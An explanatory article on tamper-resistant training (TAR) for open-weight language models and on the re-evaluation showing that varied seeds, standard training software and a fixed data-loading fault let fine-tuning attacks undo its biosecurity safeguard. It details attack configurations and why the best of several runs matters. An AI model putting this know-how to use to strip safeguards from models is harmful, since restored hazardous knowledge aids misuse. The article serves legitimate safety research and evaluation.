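# Tamper-resistant training (TAR) and the dispute over how its safeguards were tested

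## Open weights, fine-tuning attacks and what was released

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a training method for language models, meant to keep a safeguard working even if someone trains the published model further to remove it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in August 2024. Researchers from Lapis Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the work. Four months later, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton University and Google reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that modest changes to the attacks undid the safeguard in the released models.

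### Why open weights are a separate problem

The weights (or parameters) of a language model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Meta model that TAR's developers worked on, has about eight billion of them. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and Qi and colleagues point out that moderation, monitoring and access controls do not apply to it. The developer can rely only on protections built into the weights before release. Tamirisa and colleagues concede that nobody can "unrelease" a model, so if someone breaks a safeguard a year later, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

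In a talk that shares the paper's title, Mantas Mazeika (2024), one of TAR's authors, gave the usual good reasons to publish weights anyway: open models spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies and let academics do research, including safety research. He doubted that much of the work on resisting hostile prompts would exist without Meta's Llama models. But terrorist groups can also get a model that is on the internet, and he described publishing and withholding weights as two bad options.

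Before TAR, developers had two main kinds of safeguard to build into the weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning tries to suppress the knowledge itself, so that the model has nothing useful to offer even if it complies. Further training undid both. Mazeika said Llama 2's refusals held up quite well against hostile prompts, but a couple of steps of training removed them, he thought within a week of the model's release. RMU, a well-known unlearning method, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score to 31.2% on a four-choice biology test where guessing earns 25%. After the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran, most of them 1,000 steps long, the average score was back up to 64.9%, compared with 70.5% for a model with no safeguard.

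To undo a refusal, an attacker only has to restore the model's willingness to answer. To undo unlearning, he can train the model directly on the dangerous subject matter, which EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a later project on open-weight safeguards, describes as the more potent attack. If the model then scores well, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught it again. The safeguard has failed either way, but only the first case would show that the unlearning was superficial.

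Nobody in this debate requires a safeguard to last for ever. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way becomes significantly harder. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power. They reasonably argue that someone who could pay for a large part of the original training could simply train a model without safeguards. The aim is therefore to increase the computing power needed to remove a safeguard, and an evaluator has to find the working attack that needs the least.

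### What a fine-tuning run consists of

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small, specialised body of text. People routinely do it to adapt open models to legal documents or customer service. A fine-tuning attack uses the same procedure to try to remove a safeguard.

One attack that both groups ran will serve as an example. The data are 7,558 passages of biology text. At each step the software takes a batch of 64 passages, has the model predict each next word (strictly, each next token, a word or piece of a word), and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. It then works out the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Last, it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the update is

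$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The learning rate in the example is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so a weight with a gradient of 3 would fall by 0.00006. The run lasts 1,000 steps. At 64 passages a step that comes to 64,000 passages, or more than eight passes over the whole set.

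The schedule sets how the learning rate changes during the run. In the example, the rate stays constant. A common alternative is warmup, which raises the rate gradually at the start. With 30 steps of linear warmup, the rate begins at about a thirtieth of its full value. Decay lowers it again later. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The example uses AdamW, a standard choice, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to scale that weight's update.

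The example also uses full-parameter training, which updates all eight billion weights. LoRA uses less computing power. It freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix it targets, learns two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. At rank 16, the setting in the TAR paper, LoRA adjusts about 131,000 numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, compared with about 16.8 million in full-parameter training. The paper's tables list LoRA as PEFT, short for parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

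The remaining setting is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the order of the passages. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same text, learning rate and number of steps, but the different order leaves them with somewhat different weights. Trying another seed requires no skill and takes only one more run.

Together, these choices make up an attack configuration, which Tamirisa and colleagues call an "adversary". The term can mislead, because the more than two dozen adversaries they report testing TAR against were combinations of settings they chose themselves, not people trying to break in.

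### Forget sets, retain sets and the two benchmarks

To remove one kind of knowledge from a model and keep the rest, a developer needs a forget set, which is text that represents the knowledge to suppress, and a retain set, which is text on which the model should perform as well as before. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues started from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They had another language model label passages as cellular biology or not, which gave 7,558 forget passages and 42,426 retain passages. They added 54,258 forget samples from a separate public biology dataset. They kept a third dataset of 598,933 samples out of TAR's training so that they could test the safeguard on text that wasn't used to build it.

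The forget passages drawn from the Pile are about cell biology and include no weapons manuals. The developer trains the model to do badly on this text, and the attacker trains it to do well on the same or similar text. The attacker's training may not restore any dangerous ability, and both groups used a benchmark to test whether it did.

That benchmark is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which several TAR researchers had helped to write. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information rather than the hazardous information itself, on the theory that a model without the former will also lack the latter. Each question has four options, and the standard scoring procedure counts the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so a model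 with no relevant knowledge scores about 25%. Post-attack accuracy is the WMDP score after a fine-tuning attack, and a low score means that the safeguard withstood the attack.

Of the three subjects, biosecurity provides the clearest test of whether a safeguard has been broken. Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a safeguard scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions but only 47.8% on chemistry and 46.4% on cybersecurity. Breaking a safeguard can thus raise the score by 45 points in biosecurity, but by little more than 20 in the other two. Qi and colleagues tested TAR only on biosecurity.

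A low WMDP score proves little by itself, because anyone can produce one by overwriting the weights with noise. Tamirisa and colleagues make this point themselves and pair WMDP with MMLU, a general examination of 57 subjects in the same multiple-choice form. They leave out the MMLU subjects closest to the suppressed field and average the rest. Without a safeguard the model gets 67.3% on the version for biosecurity. (The paper also uses "forget set" and "retain set" for these two groups of exam questions, which invites confusion with the training text.)

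### What the developers released

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, published their code in a repository called *tamper-resistance*. It contains the code for TAR, the competing methods they compared it with, and a folder with the paper's fine-tuning attacks and a script for the MMLU test. The repository has a permissive MIT licence, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The team also released models and datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing both.

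Lapis Labs' page lists seven downloadable checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Two of them, TAR-Bio-v1 from August 2024 and TAR-Bio-v2 from October, have the finished biosecurity safeguard. Three others cover chemistry, cybersecurity and the refusal of harmful requests respectively. The remaining two have had only the unlearning step that comes before TAR's main training, so outsiders can use them to measure how much the main training adds. TAR-Bio-v2 consists of seven weight files totaling about 32 gigabytes.

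Releasing the checkpoints let critics test the claim on the developers' own models. TAR training ran on eight NVIDIA A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Without the checkpoints, a critic would have had to repeat that training, and the developers could have blamed any failure of the safeguard on a faulty copy. Because the attack code was also public, a critic could repeat an attack from the paper exactly, then change one setting and see the effect. Qi and colleagues worked this way, first with the official checkpoints and code and then with their own software.

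The chemistry forget set is private, so outsiders could not rerun the chemistry attacks on the same data, and the repository has ready-made training scripts only for biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders did have what they needed to rerun the attacks on the biosecurity model, which was the subject of the dispute.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Tamirisa and colleagues post the first version of the TAR paper |
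| 7 August 2024 | They release the code, the attack scripts and the first models |
| 14 October 2024 | They release TAR-Bio-v2, having found contaminated data in the retain set, and ask evaluators to use it |
| 10 December 2024 | Qi and colleagues publish their re-evaluation |
| 10 February 2025 | Tamirisa and colleagues post the fourth and latest version of their paper |
| 25 April 2025 | Tamirisa and colleagues present a poster at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, which also publishes Qi and colleagues in its proceedings |

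In August 2024, the developers claimed that TAR resisted thousands of fine-tuning steps. They changed this to hundreds in the abstract of the February 2025 version. The re-evaluation was written before that change, so it criticizes a claim that readers will no longer find in the TAR paper.

The two groups stayed in contact throughout. Qi and colleagues used TAR-Bio-v2 for their main results at the developers' request. The revised TAR paper thanks five of the ten re-evaluators for useful discussions and cites their work. One of the five, Peter Henderson of Princeton, had earlier published a method for making models resist harmful fine-tuning, which Mazeika named as an inspiration for TAR.

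It is unclear whether TAR failed as a technique, meaning that anyone with ordinary fine-tuning tools can remove its safeguards at little cost, or whether it works against some attacks but its threat model was too vague about which ones. A threat model states which attackers, tools and budgets a safeguard should withstand.

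## How TAR trains a model to resist fine-tuning

During TAR training, the developer repeatedly runs short fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that the same attacks would achieve less next time. These attacks, which the developer has to choose, make up a small threat model. Any claim about other attacks depends on the resistance carrying over to them.

### The precursor: self-destructing models

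The approach comes from a much smaller experiment. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to train a model so that an attacker who adapts it to a harmful task would do no better than if he had started from random weights, while the model stayed useful for other work. They measured the attacker's advantage as

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big).$$

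Here $M$ is performance on the harmful task, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\theta^r$ for random ones, and $f$ ranges over the fine-tuning procedures the attacker has the resources to try. If the difference is zero or less, the released weights are no more useful to the attacker than random ones. Because of the two maximums, only the best procedure the attacker can find counts.

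Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) is an algorithm with two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop then changes the starting weights so that the fine-tuned versions do worse on the harmful task while the model still does well on a desired one. This kind of nested training is called meta-learning.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to identify a person's profession but lose the ability to learn to identify gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned gender to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 steps of MLAC, fine-tuning the protected model to identify gender worked about as well as fine-tuning a random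 one. An older censoring method that did not simulate fine-tuning had no visible effect. MLAC's inner loop needed only 16 steps, although the test attacks ran for up to 1,000. This was early evidence that resistance to short attacks can extend to longer ones.

In this test, the attacker used an automatic search to run 50 fine-tuning trials, in which the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze could vary. The team repeated the whole search six times with different seeds and data. Fifty trials take little compute with BERT-tiny, but a good deal more with a model of eight billion weights.

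Tamirisa and colleagues kept the two loops, added a separate unlearning stage before them, and changed the outer loop's loss.

### Stage one: Random Mapping

The first stage adds an initial safeguard that makes the model perform poorly on the forget-set text before anyone attacks it. This safeguard does not have to resist tampering, and developers could use various existing unlearning methods. For the biosecurity model, the TAR team used a method of their own, Random Mapping.

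A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B) that the next layer reads. Random Mapping assigns each token a fixed vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It then trains the model so that, on forget-set text, the hidden states in every layer line up with those vectors. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\,1 - \left|\frac{h_\theta(x) \cdot r(x)}{\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert \, \lVert r(x)\rVert}\right|\,\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}),$$

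where $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the hidden states, $r(x)$ for the random vectors and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ for the ordinary next-word loss.

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula takes the absolute value, so opposite directions also count as aligned. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any direction, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or 0.016. The first term therefore starts close to 1, and training brings it towards 0. The second term keeps the model's predictions on retain-set text from deteriorating along with its other predictions.

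The target vector depends only on the token, not on the words around it. If a hidden state pointed exactly along its target, later layers could use its direction to identify the token, but not to work out what the sentence was about. Qi and colleagues point out the similarity to RMU, an older unlearning method that also pushes hidden states on forget-set text towards random vectors.

### Stage two: training against simulated attacks

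The second stage starts from the weights that stage one produced and repeats the following cycle.

1. Copy the current weights and pick one attack at random from a fixed list.
2. Fine-tune the copy with that attack for 64 steps. As in a real attack, the aim at this point is to predict the forget-set text well.
3. At intervals along the way, test the copy on a batch of forget-set text that the attack doesn't train on. Compute the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the copy is still bad at this text, and its gradient.
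4. Compute the gradient of a second loss, for general ability, on retain-set text. This one uses the original weights.
5. Discard the copy and update the original weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

For the biosecurity model the developers ran 750 cycles. That makes 48,000 steps of simulated attack for 750 updates that they actually kept. In symbols, the training looks for

$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}}).$$

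$\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the list of simulated attacks, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model's weights after one of those attacks, and $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the held-out forget-set text. The coefficients on the two losses, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$, were 4 and 1.

The $\mathbb{E}$ in this formula is an average over the simulated attacks, whereas the 2022 definition of the attacker's advantage uses a maximum. MLAC also trains on an average, so TAR's training does not differ in this respect. A low average over a short list of attacks does not rule out a single attack configuration that works.

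The retain loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

The first is the next-word loss again. The second penalises any drift of the hidden states on retain-set text away from those of a reference model $\theta_{G_0}$. (In the paper's equation, the reference is the model after stage one. In its pseudocode it is the original model, before any safeguard.)

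The developers split each forget dataset 80 to 20. They trained the simulated attacks on the larger part and computed the tamper-resistance loss on the smaller part. Earlier research had found that meta-learning works worse if its inner and outer loops use the same batches.

### Two shortcuts that make it affordable

Step 3 gives a gradient at the attacked weights, but step 5 needs one at the original weights. To see the difference, write the attack as a displacement, $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \Delta(\theta)$. If the original weights change, the attack starts from another place, sees other gradients and follows another path, so $\Delta$ changes as well. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

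$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\theta + \Delta(\theta)\big) = \left(I + \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{attack}(\theta).$$

Computing $\partial\Delta/\partial\theta$ would mean differentiating through 64 successive updates of eight billion weights, so Tamirisa and colleagues omit it by treating the displacement as a constant. They take the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it unchanged to the original ones. First-order MAML, a standard meta-learning method, uses the same straight-through approximation. The goal of MAML is to find starting weights from which a few steps of training lead to good results on many tasks, whereas the goal of TAR is to find weights from which even many steps lead to bad results on one task.

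The straight-through approximation ignores how much the attacker's training steps shrink the effect of a change in the starting point. Suppose the model has a single weight $\theta$, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 5)^2$, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the distance to 5. If the defender moves the starting point one unit further from 5, the weight ends only $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.001, units further away after 64 steps. Under the approximation, the end point would move by the full unit. This gets the direction right but overstates the defender's influence by a factor of about 850.

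In a real model, 64 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ come nowhere near convergence, so the approximation's error is presumably much smaller than in the toy case. But the toy case also shows that the task is hard because a long enough attack can end up in the same place wherever it began. The best argument for the approximation is that the tamper-resistance loss improved along the whole path of the simulated attacks, which was the intended effect of the training.

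The second shortcut is to use one simulated attack to train against attacks of many lengths. A defender wants resistance to attacks of 5, 20 or 50 steps as well as 64, but simulating every length from 1 to 64 separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps per cycle. A 64-step attack includes all the shorter ones, because the weights after step 20, for example, are the ones an attacker would have if he stopped there. So the developers run one attack and measure the tamper-resistance loss at several points along it, such as every fourth step. They use the same held-out batch at each point, which makes the combined gradient less noisy.

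This reduces the simulated steps by a factor of about 32. But the attacks in one cycle are not independent, as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. They use the same text in the same order and the same learning rate, and differ only in where they stop.

Keeping the intermediate results for every measured point until the end of the attack would have taken too much memory, so the software computes each point's gradient immediately and adds it to a running total. It also moves the outer loop's optimizer out of the graphics processors' memory while an attack runs.

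### Why TAR maximises entropy

The tamper-resistance loss has to measure how bad the model still is at predicting this text. The obvious choice is to reverse the sign of the attacker's loss, as in MLAC, so that the defender would maximise the cross-entropy that the attacker minimises. For each token, cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

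Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with maximizing the attacker's cross-entropy loss. First, cross-entropy goes to infinity as $p$, the probability the model gives the correct token, goes to zero, so training can diverge. Capping the loss fixes this. Second, even with the cap, the model learned to make the loss very high only in the first few steps of the simulated attack. The loss was low again at later steps, so the safeguard would barely hinder an attacker.

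They therefore chose to maximise entropy, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are:

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p_v \ln p_v, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}} = -H.$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary $V$. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one token, right or wrong, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is $\ln(128{,}256) \approx 11.76$. At that maximum, each token has a probability of about 0.0000078, the attacker's cross-entropy is 11.76 whatever the next token is, and the predictions contain no information about the text.

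A model could give 99% probability to a wrong token and spread the remaining 1% evenly over all the others. The right token would then get a probability of 0.01/128,255, and the attacker's cross-entropy would be about 16.4. By that measure, this model is better protected than one at the ceiling, though the two would tie if cross-entropy were capped at 11.76. Its entropy, however, is only about 0.17. A model that is confidently wrong may still have all the relevant knowledge. Henderson and colleagues encountered an extreme form of this problem in their two-way gender task, where a model can reach a very high loss by always giving the opposite of the right answer, and anyone can recover the right answers by flipping its output. The researchers added a calibration step to prevent this.

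The developers say they aim to keep the attacker's loss flat and high throughout fine-tuning, not just to raise its starting point. Over 750 training cycles with the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually stopped making progress at any point in its 64 steps. The developers support their choice of the entropy loss with training curves and an intuition, but don't derive it. The intuition is that if predictions stay spread out after fine-tuning, cross-entropy cannot have fallen far.

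TAR's developers also adapted MLAC to Llama 3, using the capped cross-entropy loss, and ran their test attacks on it. In the 2024 version of the paper, the adapted model averaged 59.6% on WMDP-Bio after the attacks, compared with 31.3% for TAR. The gap was under five points in chemistry and under two in cybersecurity, though MLAC reduced general ability more than TAR did in all three fields. The case for entropy is therefore strong in biology and less clear in the other two fields. The developers chose entropy so that the protection would last beyond the first few steps of an attack, but Qi and colleagues later traced much of the protection in full-length attacks to a loss spike in those same steps.

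### The refusal variant

For the version of TAR that trains a model to decline harmful requests in clear language, the developers used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of entropy, which makes no sense as a target for that purpose. DPO is a common way to train a model on pairs of answers, and its loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the other, relative to a reference copy of the model.

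The simulated attack fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on harmful answers from a public dialogue dataset. During the attack, the outer loop computes the DPO loss on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, with the refusal preferred. The aim is to find weights that still favour refusing after someone has trained the model to comply. Training took 100 cycles instead of 750, with the tamper-resistance weight at 0.1 instead of 4. By the end, the model favoured the refusal almost every time throughout the simulated attack. The developers then trained it for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to restore some of its conversational ability.

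### What the simulated attacks had in common

The list for the biosecurity model had six attacks, which combined two learning rates ($2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$) with three choices of text: the forget passages from the Pile, the forget samples from the second biology dataset, and retain-set text followed by forget passages from the Pile. All six used AdamW, a batch size of 64 and full-parameter training, with a constant learning rate and no warmup.

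The developers added the third kind of attack after similar attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. In these attacks, the software switched from harmless text to the forget set at a random point, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 3. The distribution's mean is two thirds, so on average the attacks took about 43 steps on harmless text and then 21 on the forget set.

TAR used nine attacks for chemistry and four for cybersecurity. The chemistry attacks included some that trained on retain-set text alone and some that used a learning rate ten times lower, $2 \times 10^{-6}$. All attacks used the same optimizer, batch size, schedule and type of training.

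The biosecurity model was therefore never trained against LoRA, or against a learning rate that rose gradually or fell later. Every simulated attack began at the full rate with a freshly initialised optimizer. A short list of attacks limited the computation, because each simulated attack requires 64 updates of the entire model. But the six attacks differed mainly in their text and hardly at all in how they trained on it. Resistance to other ways of training would have to come from generalisation, which no term in the objective rewards.

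### Which parts do the work

The February 2025 revision of the TAR paper reports ablations, which test a method with one component removed. Removing stage two, the simulated attacks, raised the average WMDP-Bio score after the developers' test attacks from 35.2% to 61.6%. Removing stage one, Random Mapping, raised the score before any attack from 28.1% to 47.3%. Random Mapping thus accounts for much of the initial suppression, and the simulated attacks for most of the suppression that survives fine-tuning.

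The 2024 text has somewhat better figures for the full method:

| Version of the biosecurity model (2024 figures, %) | MMLU without related subjects | WMDP-Bio before attacks | WMDP-Bio after attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Full TAR | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Without stage two | 59.7 | 27.3 | 59.4 |
| Without stage one | 62.5 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| Without the hidden-state term in the retain loss | 49.6 | 26.6 | 38.7 |
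| Tamper-resistance weight of 1 instead of 4 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 |

The two versions of the paper are consistent on stage two but differ on how much stage one, Random Mapping, contributes to resistance. In the 2024 version, leaving out stage one raised the average score after attacks from 31.3% to 46.9%, and Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that it was important for robustness. In the revision, the model without stage one scored 35.5% after attacks, nearly the same as the full method's 35.2%. Based on the later figures, Random Mapping lowers the score before an attack but barely changes the average afterward.

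The revised figure is also odd because, without stage one, the model averaged 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after them, so at least some of the attacks must have made it worse at biology questions. A low score after an attack can therefore mean that fine-tuning damaged the model, which helps the defender only if the attacker can't train it in a less damaging way.

Raising the tamper-resistance weight makes the model safer but less useful. Going from 1 to 4 lowered the average score after attacks (lower is safer) by 9.5 points, but it also lowered general knowledge by 7.6 points. The developers chose the higher setting, and the finished model scored 12.4 points lower on MMLU than the unprotected one. The hidden-state term in the retain loss seems to help with both safety and general knowledge, since the model did worse on both without it. The table gives single averages with no error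 ranges, so the smaller gaps may be partly chance.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared training with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then fine-tuned each resulting model for 1,000 steps on biology text that TAR had not used, at a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, and tracked the attacker's loss. The loss plateaued in every case before it dropped, and longer simulated attacks generally made the plateau higher and longer. Henderson and colleagues had also found, in their small experiment, that more steps in the inner loop blocked the harmful task better.

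The developers stopped at 64 simulated steps because each one adds computation. Their comparison tracks the attacker's loss, not his WMDP score, and they caution that a drop in the loss often, but not always, brings the knowledge back. Since the plateau in the loss eventually ends, the safeguard only delays the attacker. This fits the stated aim of making removal more expensive, provided that an attacker cannot shorten the delay by changing another setting.

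## Repeating the same attacks with other seeds and software

Qi and colleagues began by repeating attacks that the developers had already tried, since a new seed is the smallest change an attacker can make to a failed attack. They ran three configurations from the TAR paper on TAR-Bio-v2, using the developers' code and changing it only to correct errors. All three attacks train the full model for 1,000 steps on the forget passages from the Pile, with AdamW and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

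| Configuration | Batch size | Learning-rate schedule | Published WMDP-Bio score after the attack | Best of five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Constant | No recovery | Above 60% |
| 2 | 64 | Constant | About 45% | Above 60% |
| 3 | 64 | 30 steps of warmup, then constant | No recovery | Above 60% |

The re-evaluators ran each of the three configurations five times with different seeds. Each published score fell within the range of the five new ones, so the attacks can produce the results the developers reported. But the best run of each configuration exceeded 60% accuracy. The re-evaluators measured 28.1% for TAR-Bio-v2 before any attack and 71.1% for the unprotected model, so the best runs recovered roughly three quarters of the suppressed accuracy, or more.

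Qi and colleagues also tested the attacked models on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. With some configurations and seeds, the scores in those fields recovered too, although the attacks used text about biology.

### Why the best run counts

An attacker whose attempt fails loses only computing time, since he can start again from the weights he downloaded. He can tell whether an attempt worked by watching the loss and trying some public test questions. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR kept biology scores low after an attack, the model's general ability was also low. The attacker therefore has little reason to keep a model from a failed run and will try another seed.

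Suppose that a single run restores the knowledge with probability $p$. Every run starts from the same checkpoint and draws its seed independently, so the probability of at least one success in $k$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding on each run, an attacker who runs it five times has a $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$ chance of succeeding at least once. With nine runs, the chance is 96%.

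The 30% is only an illustration. Qi and colleagues show the spread of scores in box plots and give no success rate, and five runs are too few to estimate one well. But their results make a very low rate unlikely. If each run had a 10% chance of passing 60%, a set of five runs would include at least one success about 41% of the time, and all three sets would do so only about 7% of the time.

TAR is supposed to increase the computation needed to remove its safeguard, so an attacker's failed runs count in its favor. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, or about 3.3 at a 30% success rate. Qi and colleagues estimate that one run of the second configuration takes roughly $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, which would make the expected total about $3 \times 10^{18}$. Five full attempts take 5,000 training steps, whereas the developers simulated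 48,000 steps of attack to build the safeguard. Developers usually have far more computation available than attackers, so this ratio isn't damning, but multiplying the attacker's expected computation by 3.3 is a small gain for that much training.

The average run is the right measure for someone who fine-tunes the model once, for an innocent reason, and wants to know what will probably happen to the safeguard. Qi and colleagues call this an average-case safety problem, and distinguish it from the worst-case security problem of stopping a person who is trying to break the safeguard. TAR's developers set out to solve the security problem but reported mainly averages. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers repeat every attack with several seeds and report the worst result for the defence, because the defender can't control which seed an attacker picks.

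### The same settings in other software

TAR's developers had written their own trainer, the program that carries out a fine-tuning run. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on the same checkpoint with Hugging Face's standard trainer, which many people use and contributors have improved over several years. They kept the text, learning rate, batch size and number of steps the same.

The attacks were more stable and generally more successful with the standard trainer, and scores after the attack were more often high. With the developers' trainer, the result of a given configuration could vary a great deal from seed to seed.

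The reason for this is not obvious, because the re-evaluators had matched the two set-ups closely. They used four NVIDIA H100 processors for both and accumulated gradients over the same number of batches. To follow the developers' procedure, they also computed the loss in their own code on every token except padding (filler that brings short passages up to a common length). They don't trace the difference to any one part of the software. Evidently, even a complete row in a table of attack configurations omits something that affects whether TAR resists the attack.

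The result with the standard trainer is more informative about the safeguard, since an attacker would probably use the standard tool. Developers who write their own attacks can also be biased. A mistake that weakens an attack makes the defence look stronger, and a developer who gets the result he hoped for has less reason to look for a mistake. Qi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to use widely used, well-tested attack software. Custom software can still suit other purposes, and TAR's nested training loops need some, but the strength of a defence should not depend on which trainer the evaluator uses.

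### The data-loading fault

A fault in how the developers' code loaded data helps explain why they didn't notice how much the outcome varied with the seed.

Their code specified a random order for the passages, but then passed the data loader, the component that feeds passages to the model, to a library that divides the work among several processors. Qi and colleagues found that this library could replace the random order with a sequential one, or generate the random order from a default seed instead of the one the user had set. Either way, a researcher could change the seed, run the attack again and get the passages in the same order as before, which would make the results look more repeatable than they were. To avoid both problems, the re-evaluators shuffled the dataset themselves before passing it to the loader.

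The order of the passages can change the course of a run because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. An early difference can therefore affect later updates, even in a 1,000-step run, which goes more than ten times through the 80% of the forget passages that the code uses for attacks.

### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in an appendix to the February 2025 revision of their paper, confirming that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data. They attributed the problem to Hugging Face's software for distributing data among processors, which overrode the user's seed with a default one. As a result, the data orders in their original tests were a subset of those used in TAR's training.

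The developers meant their test attacks to show how well TAR resists fine-tuning it wasn't trained against. Many of these attacks differed from the training attacks in their text, optimizer or learning rate, but the order of the data was familiar. This is a more serious problem than a missing error bar, because part of the measured resistance may have been resistance to particular sequences of passages, which an attacker with another seed would not use. The simulated attacks used in training were far too short to cover a full 1,000-step run, but a familiar opening could still have helped if the early steps of a run determine where it ends up.

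After correcting the fault, the developers repeated one 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders and plotted the attacker's loss. In all five runs, the loss stayed on a plateau for about 500 steps, after which the runs diverged. The developers say they saw the same consistency at 500 steps in nearly all of their attack configurations. They reran their main tests at that length with three seeds per configuration and now report the average. They also stress that TAR resists attacks much longer than the 64-step ones it trains against.

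The reply concedes the central point of the seed experiment, that whether the safeguard holds at 1,000 steps, the length of the attacks Qi and colleagues repeated, depends on the data order. The revised average score after attacks is also somewhat worse, at 35.2% compared with 31.3% earlier, even though the attacks now last 500 steps and most of the earlier ones lasted 1,000. Shorter attacks would be expected to recover less, although the two lists of attacks are not identical.

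The seed experiment does not refute the developers' narrower claim that TAR makes these attacks take longer. Qi and colleagues ran the original configurations to 1,000 steps, so their scores don't show how the model would have done at 500. A plateau of 500 steps is nearly eight times as long as the attacks in TAR's training and far longer than other unlearning methods managed. When the developers ran a biosecurity attack on a model protected with LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, the loss fell in under 20 steps to the level at which knowledge usually returns. For an attacker who changes nothing else, the attack takes at least 25 times as long against TAR as against LLMU.

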